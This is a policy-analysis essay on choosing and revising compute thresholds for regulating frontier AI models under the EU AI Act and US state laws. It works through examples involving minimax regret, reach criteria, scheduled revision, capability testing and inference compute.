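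| Rule | Line if gains are equal at every scale | Line if gains shrink by 0.3 per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 3.6 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Minimax regret, miss four times as costly | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Lowest average cost, miss four times as costly | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| No miss on the three paths | 9.1 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 5% chance of a miss | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

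The two rules that use the same costs, one with scenarios and the other with a distribution, give thresholds within a factor of 1.5 of each other. Most of the spread in the table comes from how cautious the regulator wants to be.

A regulator can also measure regret afterwards. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) does this for models that flag suspicious transactions. The researchers choose an enforcement threshold using past data, hold it fixed, and compare its losses on new data with those of an "oracle" threshold optimised on that data. They point out that the fixed threshold can perform poorly even while the model still ranks transactions well. Similarly, a compute threshold could end up in the wrong place even if larger models remain more dangerous than smaller ones and compute therefore still ranks them correctly.

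### Searching for failures

Robust decision making starts from a proposed policy and searches for the futures in which it fails. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed it for problems of deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or the right model. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes AI regulation as such a problem and argues for rules that can respond quickly to changing conditions.

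Applied to a compute threshold, the method would have four steps:

1. Pick some candidate lines and define what counts as failure.
2. Give each uncertain quantity a range, and run a model on thousands of combinations drawn from across those ranges.
3. Use a search algorithm to find simple conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. Change the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again.

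Take the minimax-regret line of 1.6 × 10^24, which is 1.8 orders of magnitude below 10^26. Let efficiency growth vary from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and let the shrinkage per order of magnitude, s, vary from 0 to 0.4. The line has a miss whenever:

$$\frac{G}{1+s} > 1.8$$

If gains do not shrink, the line fails once efficiency grows faster than fourfold a year. With a shrinkage of 0.4, it holds up to about sevenfold. The line is therefore safe below fourfold and unsafe above about sevenfold, and between those rates its safety depends on how gains change with scale. This result is more useful to a regulator than a single percentage because it identifies two things to measure and the values at which the policy should change.

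However, the analyst spread the runs across the ranges without regard to likelihood, so a 30% failure rate among the runs does not mean a 30% chance of failure. Estimating that chance requires a joint distribution, so the correlation matters again.

### Does efficiency growth make the lines unworkable?

All these rules assume that a fixed threshold is worth having, which Hooker doubts. She argues that a hard-coded threshold is likely to fail because the relation between compute and performance changes too fast for anyone to know where to set it. She cites small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters, and a growing number of large models have scored below the best small model on a public leaderboard.

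These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws set their thresholds in operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 22 times as much text takes about as many operations as training a 176-billion-parameter one. So the examples show that size is a poor guide to performance, but they are weaker evidence that compute is a poor guide too. Her wider claim, that better data and techniques such as fine-tuning let developers get better performance from less compute, is well supported.

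Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's account lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for. They accept that efficiency gains lower the threshold but say these gains set only an upper limit on how fast it has to fall. Society may learn to defend itself against a given capability, or the capability may turn out to help defenders more than attackers. In the example, N would still fall to 3.6 × 10^24, but a model at that level might no longer be dangerous. Such a model could also become more dangerous if attackers grow more numerous or more willing to use AI.

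They also suggest a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude for future post-training improvements. The central and 5% lines in the example happen to be the same distance apart, but their buffer is a judgement about fine-tuning and similar techniques and does not come from a distribution.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a threshold that misses some dangerous models can still be useful. It separates two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. An access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while a performance effect raises what each developer can achieve with the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, and others later. Overseeing those spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", which governments can use to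 prepare defences.

In the example, a developer with a constant budget of a tenth of the leader's compute takes about two years to reach the leader's capability if efficiency grows threefold a year, and about 15 months if it grows sixfold. If gains shrink by 0.3 per order of magnitude, the delay at threefold growth is about 2.7 years. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders can end the delay at once by publishing their models' parameters.

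Much of the dispute is about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover one fixed capability should fall as algorithms improve, but one meant to cover the leading models should rise. In the example, the first falls by 1.44 orders of magnitude in three years while the second rises by 1.80 with the largest training run, so two thresholds that start equal end up about 1,700-fold apart. The choice between scenarios and simulations matters much less. The AI Act is closer to the second purpose. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and under its amendment clause the thresholds should "reflect the state of the art" (as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu).

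Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) make the same choice in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the European Commission's research centre. They recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed capability gets harder as algorithms improve. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that they would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

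### Lines that nobody can enforce

A threshold that covers only the leaders is not enough for a government that wants to ban dangerous training instead of asking for reports on it. Barnett examines a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a threshold and monitor large groups of chips. He cites estimates that efficiency improves between threefold and 60-fold a year. As efficiency improves, the threshold has to fall, and dangerous training becomes possible on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer chip were enough for dangerous training, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

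Barnett also lists which problems cause or worsen others. Algorithmic progress makes distributed training, which spreads a run across many small sites, more dangerous, and hidden hardware makes both worse. The table, much like a cross-impact matrix, records the direction of each link but gives no probabilities. Because it may be impossible to tell when control has been lost, Barnett recommends acting conservatively, which here means accepting only a very small chance of a miss. A 1% limit would set the example's threshold at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

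A threshold that low may be impossible to enforce. By Heim and Koessler's figure for the A100, 100 of those chips running at their rated speed could perform 1.5 × 10^23 operations in about eight weeks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies detecting hidden computing capacity as the part of an international agreement most likely to fail as the threshold falls. It assesses enforcement at several threshold levels, but each only at a single point in time, and notes that how long current enforcement measures remain viable depends on how fast algorithms and hardware improve.

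Better monitoring would take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that metering built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. At the example's average rate, efficiency would improve by 2.6 to 3.8 orders of magnitude over those 5.5 to 8 years, and the compute needed for the capability would fall from 10^26 to between 2.3 × 10^23 and 1.4 × 10^22.

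Governments could try to slow the fall by restricting research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) guesses that an agreement would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. It also notes that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, so the restrictions would weaken as AI took over more of the research.

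These papers do not show that the existing laws are unworkable. Barnett says that comprehensive monitoring may not be directly relevant to rules based mainly on liability or reporting. A reporting law can still work if it misses some developers, as long as it covers the leading ones, whereas a ban may fail if it misses one.

Inference is a more immediate problem for both. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the line can gain capability if its operator uses more compute on each answer. The gain levels off, though, and a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. If heavy inference were worth a tenfold increase in training compute, every line in the example would have to fall by another factor of ten.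 Efficiency and deployment would also become more closely linked, because the developers with the most serving capacity could raise their models' capabilities the furthest.

### What regulators have published

No regulator appears to have published a probabilistic derivation of its compute threshold. Hooker wrote in 2024 that no policy with such a threshold had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. The Commission did give a reason for its figure, quoted in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which is that the threshold approximates the compute used for the most advanced models at the time and that the capabilities of models above it "are not yet well enough understood". This explains why the threshold is near the 2023 frontier, but it includes no estimate of how many dangerous models would fall below the threshold or how soon the threshold would go out of date.

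Ansari notes that Article 51(3) contains no automatic formula for adjusting the threshold. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call for a "substantial safety margin" when experts use capability tests to reset a threshold, but do not say how large it should be. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

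No published study appears to compare scenarios with a stochastic model on the same threshold decision, or to use robust decision making or minimax regret to set a compute threshold. The forecasts by Kumar and Manning and by Epoch AI come closest, but both take the existing thresholds as given.

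## Which threshold designs depend least on the correlation?

A regulator who cannot measure the correlation between the drivers can choose a threshold design that depends on it less. The regulator can tie the threshold to the largest training run, combine it with a second criterion such as reach, revise it on a schedule, or use it only to select models for testing. Frequent revision and selection for testing depend least on the correlation, while a rule that requires a model to cross two thresholds at once depends on it most.

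| Design | What the regulator needs to know about the links |
|---|---|
| Frontier-relative threshold | Nothing to keep the number of covered models steady, but how compute and efficiency growth combine to predict when dangerous models drop out |
| Compute and reach, both required | How often high compute and high reach occur in the same model |
| Compute or reach, either enough | The same, though a wrong guess changes the result much less |
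| Scheduled updating | How the drivers move together over months instead of years |
| Capability tests above a compute line | Very little, if the line is low enough |

### A line that follows the frontier

In their study for the European Commission, Erben and colleagues describe a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. If the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. When the largest run quadruples, so does the threshold, so nobody has to forecast compute growth. Efficiency growth doesn't affect the number of covered models either, because coverage depends only on how runs compare in size. This is why Kumar and Manning's forecast for models near the frontier stays almost level.

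The trouble is that the line can rise past models that are still dangerous. Suppose the largest run uses 10^26 FLOP, the line is at 10^25, and a dangerous capability currently needs a run of the largest size. Each year the line rises by g_C orders of magnitude, while the compute needed for the capability falls by g_A. They meet after:

$$t = \frac{1}{g_C + g_A}\ \text{years}$$

With fourfold compute growth and threefold efficiency growth, that takes 11 months. Developers can then train equally capable models without crossing the line. A fixed line at 10^25 would have covered such models for 25 months.

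How long a fixed threshold holds depends only on efficiency growth, but a frontier-relative threshold depends on the sum of compute and efficiency growth, so the correlation between them matters. With the spreads from the three-driver example, the chance that developers can reach the capability below a frontier-relative threshold within eight months is 5% if the growth rates are independent and 8% if their correlation is 0.5. A frontier-relative threshold is therefore a poor choice for a law meant to cover one fixed capability.

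Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify the leading models instead. When older capabilities spread to smaller models, they would rather use other legal tools than lower the threshold, because lowering it could bring in many outdated models. This is reasonable if those tools exist and governments use the 11 months to prepare. Legislators could also keep duties in place for models already covered when the threshold rises, but this would not cover new, smaller models with the same capability.

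The design also depends on the size of the largest training run, which outsiders often have to estimate. If that run turns out to be twice as big as the regulator thought, the threshold doubles. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories could disclose information strategically to move the threshold, and that other developers would find it hard to plan. For example, a company preparing a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP might gain or lose regulatory duties because of a rival's announcement. Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall growth trend of frontier runs as a more robust alternative.

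### Two lines at once

Suppose a compute line captures the top 10% of models and a reach line captures the 10% with the most users. If p is the share of models above both lines, the share above at least one is:

$$10\% + 10\% - p$$

The table gives both shares, using a Gaussian copula for the dependence.

| Correlation between compute and reach | Models above both lines | Models above at least one |
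|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.07% | 19.9% |
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If a regulator assumes independence when the correlation is really 0.5, a rule that requires both criteria will produce more than three times as many files as expected, while a rule that requires only one will produce 12% fewer. Changing the copula doesn't alter this pattern. If 10% of cases exceed each threshold, Fréchet's limits put the share above both anywhere from 0 to 10%, and the share above at least one between 10% and 20%.

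This correlation describes whether the models that used the most compute also have the most users at a given moment, which is separate from whether compute and users grow together. A regulator that collects compute and user figures can count the models above both thresholds without ten years of data. It needs to forecast only how that count will change, for example if developers begin restricting their largest models to a few customers.

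The better rule depends on the harm. Requiring both criteria makes sense for harm that arises only when a very capable model is also widely used. But if a single user can do serious damage with a capable model, this rule exempts the model until it is widely used.

The AI Act is closer to the "either" rule, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains, and the scientific panel can prompt a decision with a "qualified alert". The criteria include benchmark results and the number of registered end-users, according to the Austrian regulator RTR. They also include whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the law presumes once a provider has made the model available to at least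 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Passing the threshold of 10,000 business users creates a presumption about market impact, which the Commission weighs with other factors when deciding whether to classify a model. The count includes businesses that have access to a model but don't use it, so a model offered through a large cloud platform could pass the threshold with little use.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure actual use. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. People who only read an article the chatbot wrote are excluded, since otherwise nearly every internet user would count.

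Their method has four steps:

1. Companies that make models available and serve more than a set number of users, probably in the thousands, report to the regulator every month.
2. For each model, they count the registered users who sent more than N requests that month. For services without registration, they count internet addresses instead.
3. They separately count customers who reach the model through a programming interface, which lets other software call it.
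4. The regulator adds up each model's users across all the companies offering it and compares the total with a trigger, perhaps in the millions.

Counting only API customers would miss most of the people who use a model through those customers' apps, because one customer may run an app with a million users. Under the proposal, the app's operator reports those users too. This counts some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues think the effect is negligible. They reject download counts and search volumes as too far removed from use, and surveys because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. Since nobody yet knows how users are spread across models, they suggest starting the reports several months before fixing the trigger. That would also give a regulator the data to fill in the table above for real models.

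Röttger and colleagues concede that a reach criterion would extend the law to popular models with weaker capabilities, burdening more companies and perhaps drawing attention away from the most severe risks. They argue that wide use creates risks of its own. A slight political or cultural bias matters little in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions, even if the model is far from the frontier. They do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they consider these milder harms almost certain to be happening already.

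That defence supports an "either" rule, though the Act's wording is ambiguous. Under Recital 111, in the explanatory preamble, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider whose model was widely used but lacked those capabilities could use that definition to challenge a decision based on reach alone.

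The American state laws impose their heavier duties only on developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold. Revenue is counted across the whole company, so a firm can exceed $500 million through business unrelated to AI. A start-up funded by investors can stay below that threshold while serving millions of people for free. The two tests also overlap less as training gets cheaper. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, a run at 10^26 FLOP costs 14% of $500 million. If the price halves, a developer with $250 million in revenue can train the same model for the same share of its revenue and avoid the heavier duties.

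Such a developer could be as dangerous as a richer one. The lighter duties would still require it to report a serious incident to the state, but it would not have to publish a framework for preventing one.

### Revising the line

The correlation matters less when the regulator updates the threshold often, because growth has less time to add up between updates. The table repeats the earlier calculation for a capability whose harm grows with use, with a 5% chance of a miss. The margin is how far below the central estimate the regulator must set the threshold.

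| Time the line has to hold | Margin if efficiency and deployment growth are independent | Margin if their correlation is 0.5 | Error from wrongly assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25-fold | 51-fold | Line 2.1 times too high |
| 12 months | 2.9-fold | 3.7-fold | Line 1.3 times too high |
| 9 months | 2.2-fold | 2.7-fold | Line 1.2 times too high |

The correlation hardly matters over nine months. These figures assume that growth rates persist, so halving the period halves the uncertainty. If growth instead varied randomly from month to month, the uncertainty would shrink by less.

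They also assume that the regulator knows how efficient algorithms are at the start of each period. Erben and colleagues say that measuring efficiency at frontier scale is prohibitively expensive, and ask whether enforcement authorities could fund targeted experiments. Without new measurements, a regulator who assumed Ho and colleagues' growth rate for a year would estimate efficiency to be 3.8 times higher than one who assumed Patel and Han's. That error is larger than any the correlation causes over a year, and more frequent meetings would not remove it.

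In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which amends specified parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. A threshold reviewed every six months would therefore have to remain suitable for nine to twelve months after the Commission collected its data, plus the time spent drafting.

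Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year to check how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved, and whether algorithms have become more efficient. They also recommend that an expert body follow developments between reviews and call an early review if necessary. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to keep covering the same number of frontier models has to allow for twofold growth over six months.

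Counting also replaces a forecast that has proved very uncertain. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals ranged from as few as 25 models to as many as 2,007.

Developers could reasonably object that they cannot plan around a threshold that moves every six months. They often plan infrastructure three to twelve months before training, and training usually takes another two to six months. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish projected ranges for future thresholds and avoid changing the rules mid-project except in an emergency. This would help honest developers, but predictable reviews would also let others schedule a large run just before the threshold fell or just after it rose.

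The power to update a threshold is useful only if someone uses it. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, and the Commission appears to have made no change by late November 2026, more than seven months after Bertuzzi reported that it had not committed to one. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable. The amended text still has the 10^25 threshold. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary from 20 November, covers new deadlines and bans but no new compute threshold. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) does not mention one either in its report on November meetings of the Act's AI Board and Advisory Forum.

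From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the statute's definitions, including the one that contains the 10^26-operation threshold, but only the legislature can change them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised the state to make thresholds adaptable and to let policymakers replace the metric itself if it stopped working. The yearly review could also recommend a new metric, such as the number of users instead of operations.

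An automatic frontier-relative threshold doesn't depend on political will, because it moves even if officials do nothing. But it moves only with the largest training run, while a review can also respond to efficiency gains or to evidence that covered models are safe. A law could combine the two by letting the threshold follow the frontier automatically and giving officials the power to stop it.

### Testing the models that cross

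Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold only as a first filter before capability tests. Such a threshold can catch harmless models too, as long as it is low enough that few dangerous ones fall below it. The tests then measure the combined effect of compute, data and algorithms, so the regulator does not need to know how much each contributed.

The link between the two stages' errors has little effect on the share of dangerous models that escape. Suppose 5% of dangerous models fall below the line and the tests would miss 10% of all dangerous models. Then 14.5% escape if the errors are independent, 10% escape if the tests would also miss every dangerous model below the line, and no more than 15% can escape however the errors are linked.

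One of the studies in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a test that combines scores from several general benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and HumanEval, which covers programming. The weights come from principal components analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most across models. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its combined score passes a threshold based on a reference model that the enforcement authority chooses.

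The right reference model depends on what the threshold is for. If the authority keeps the same one for years, the test tracks a fixed level of capability, but if it always uses the newest leading model, the test is relative to the frontier and will stop covering older models as the leaders improve. Either way, the authority can see what models do without forecasting growth. General benchmarks are an imperfect guide to danger, though, since a high score in mathematics is little evidence of whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

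Testing also takes a lot of staff time. Suppose, for illustration, that a full evaluation takes four people six weeks and that each employee works 44 weeks a year. The EU's 36-person evaluation unit could then complete 66 evaluations a year if its staff did nothing else. Evaluating the 165 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028 would take two and a half years. If one person first spent a week screening each model and a fifth of the models went on to full evaluation, the work would take about 60% of the unit's capacity for one year.

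The Commission already has some of the powers this would require. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August 2026, and can carry out its own evaluation under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient. The office has also asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" through the European Commission's *Call for participants*. An open letter described by Uuk argues that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what providers report about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check their compute figures and test results.

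Delay is harder to fix than cost. Nobody can test a model until it is finished, and by then its weights may have been stolen or leaked, or the developer may already be using it internally. The compute line helps by giving advance notice. Erben and colleagues propose a first notification when the developer commits chips to the run, typically three to four weeks before training, followed by more detailed reports once training ends and once the model is final. A regulator that needs four weeks to prepare a test can therefore start long before the model is ready.

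Another proposal is to ask developers to predict their model's final test results from early ones. A developer whose predictions prove badly wrong does not understand how its model is changing, and the regulator could respond with extra requirements. This partly addresses the complaint that tests come late, because the regulator can act on a failed prediction during training. The regulator would still miss a dangerous model trained below the compute threshold unless someone reported it or the Commission designated it separately.

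### Compute spent after training

All four designs miss some capability if they measure the model only as it leaves training. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out this gap in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Erben and colleagues, who also list it as a weakness, would count all computation that directly contributes to changing a deployed model's parameters. But a model that runs for an hour before answering uses a great deal of compute without changing any parameters, so their count would exclude that compute.

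Some inference happens during training and is easier to include. In self-play, a system generates attempts and learns from them, and developers also use models to write training data for other models. Hardware-based measurement uses the number of chips, their speed, the running time and how fully the developer used them. Erben and colleagues note that this method captures inference during training whatever the technique, provided the developer controls the chips. It misses that inference when the developer buys the answers from another company's model.

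A regulator could close the remaining gap by converting inference into an equivalent amount of training. Suppose that using 100 times the normal compute per answer improves a model as much as training it with 10 times the compute. With I for the multiple of normal inference compute, the adjusted count is:

$$C_{\text{adjusted}} = C \times \sqrt{I}$$

A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would then count as 2 × 10^26 at a hundredfold inference budget, enough to cross the US thresholds. The exchange rate in this example is invented, and the real one varies by task and eventually stops rising. The law would also have to specify an inference budget, since a user can always run more inference. A developer's serving capacity limits how much inference it can offer, so the adjusted count would depend on the link between compute and deployment, which a threshold based only on training compute avoids.

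Testing at several inference budgets is simpler and needs no exchange rate. If a test has 1,000 tasks that normally cost 10 cents each, one run costs $100 and a run with a hundred times the compute costs $10,000, which is very little compared with a training run costing tens of millions. The regulator would see whether a model becomes dangerous when its user spends more, and whether its scores are still rising at the largest budget tested. If they are, a user with a larger budget could get more out of the model than the test showed, so the regulator would need to test again when prices fell or better tools appeared.

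A reach threshold does not fill this gap, because a very small number of people can account for a large amount of inference. An employee who runs 10,000 copies of a model on a research problem counts as one user under Röttger and colleagues' method. To cover this, a law would have to count the compute that developers use to run models internally.
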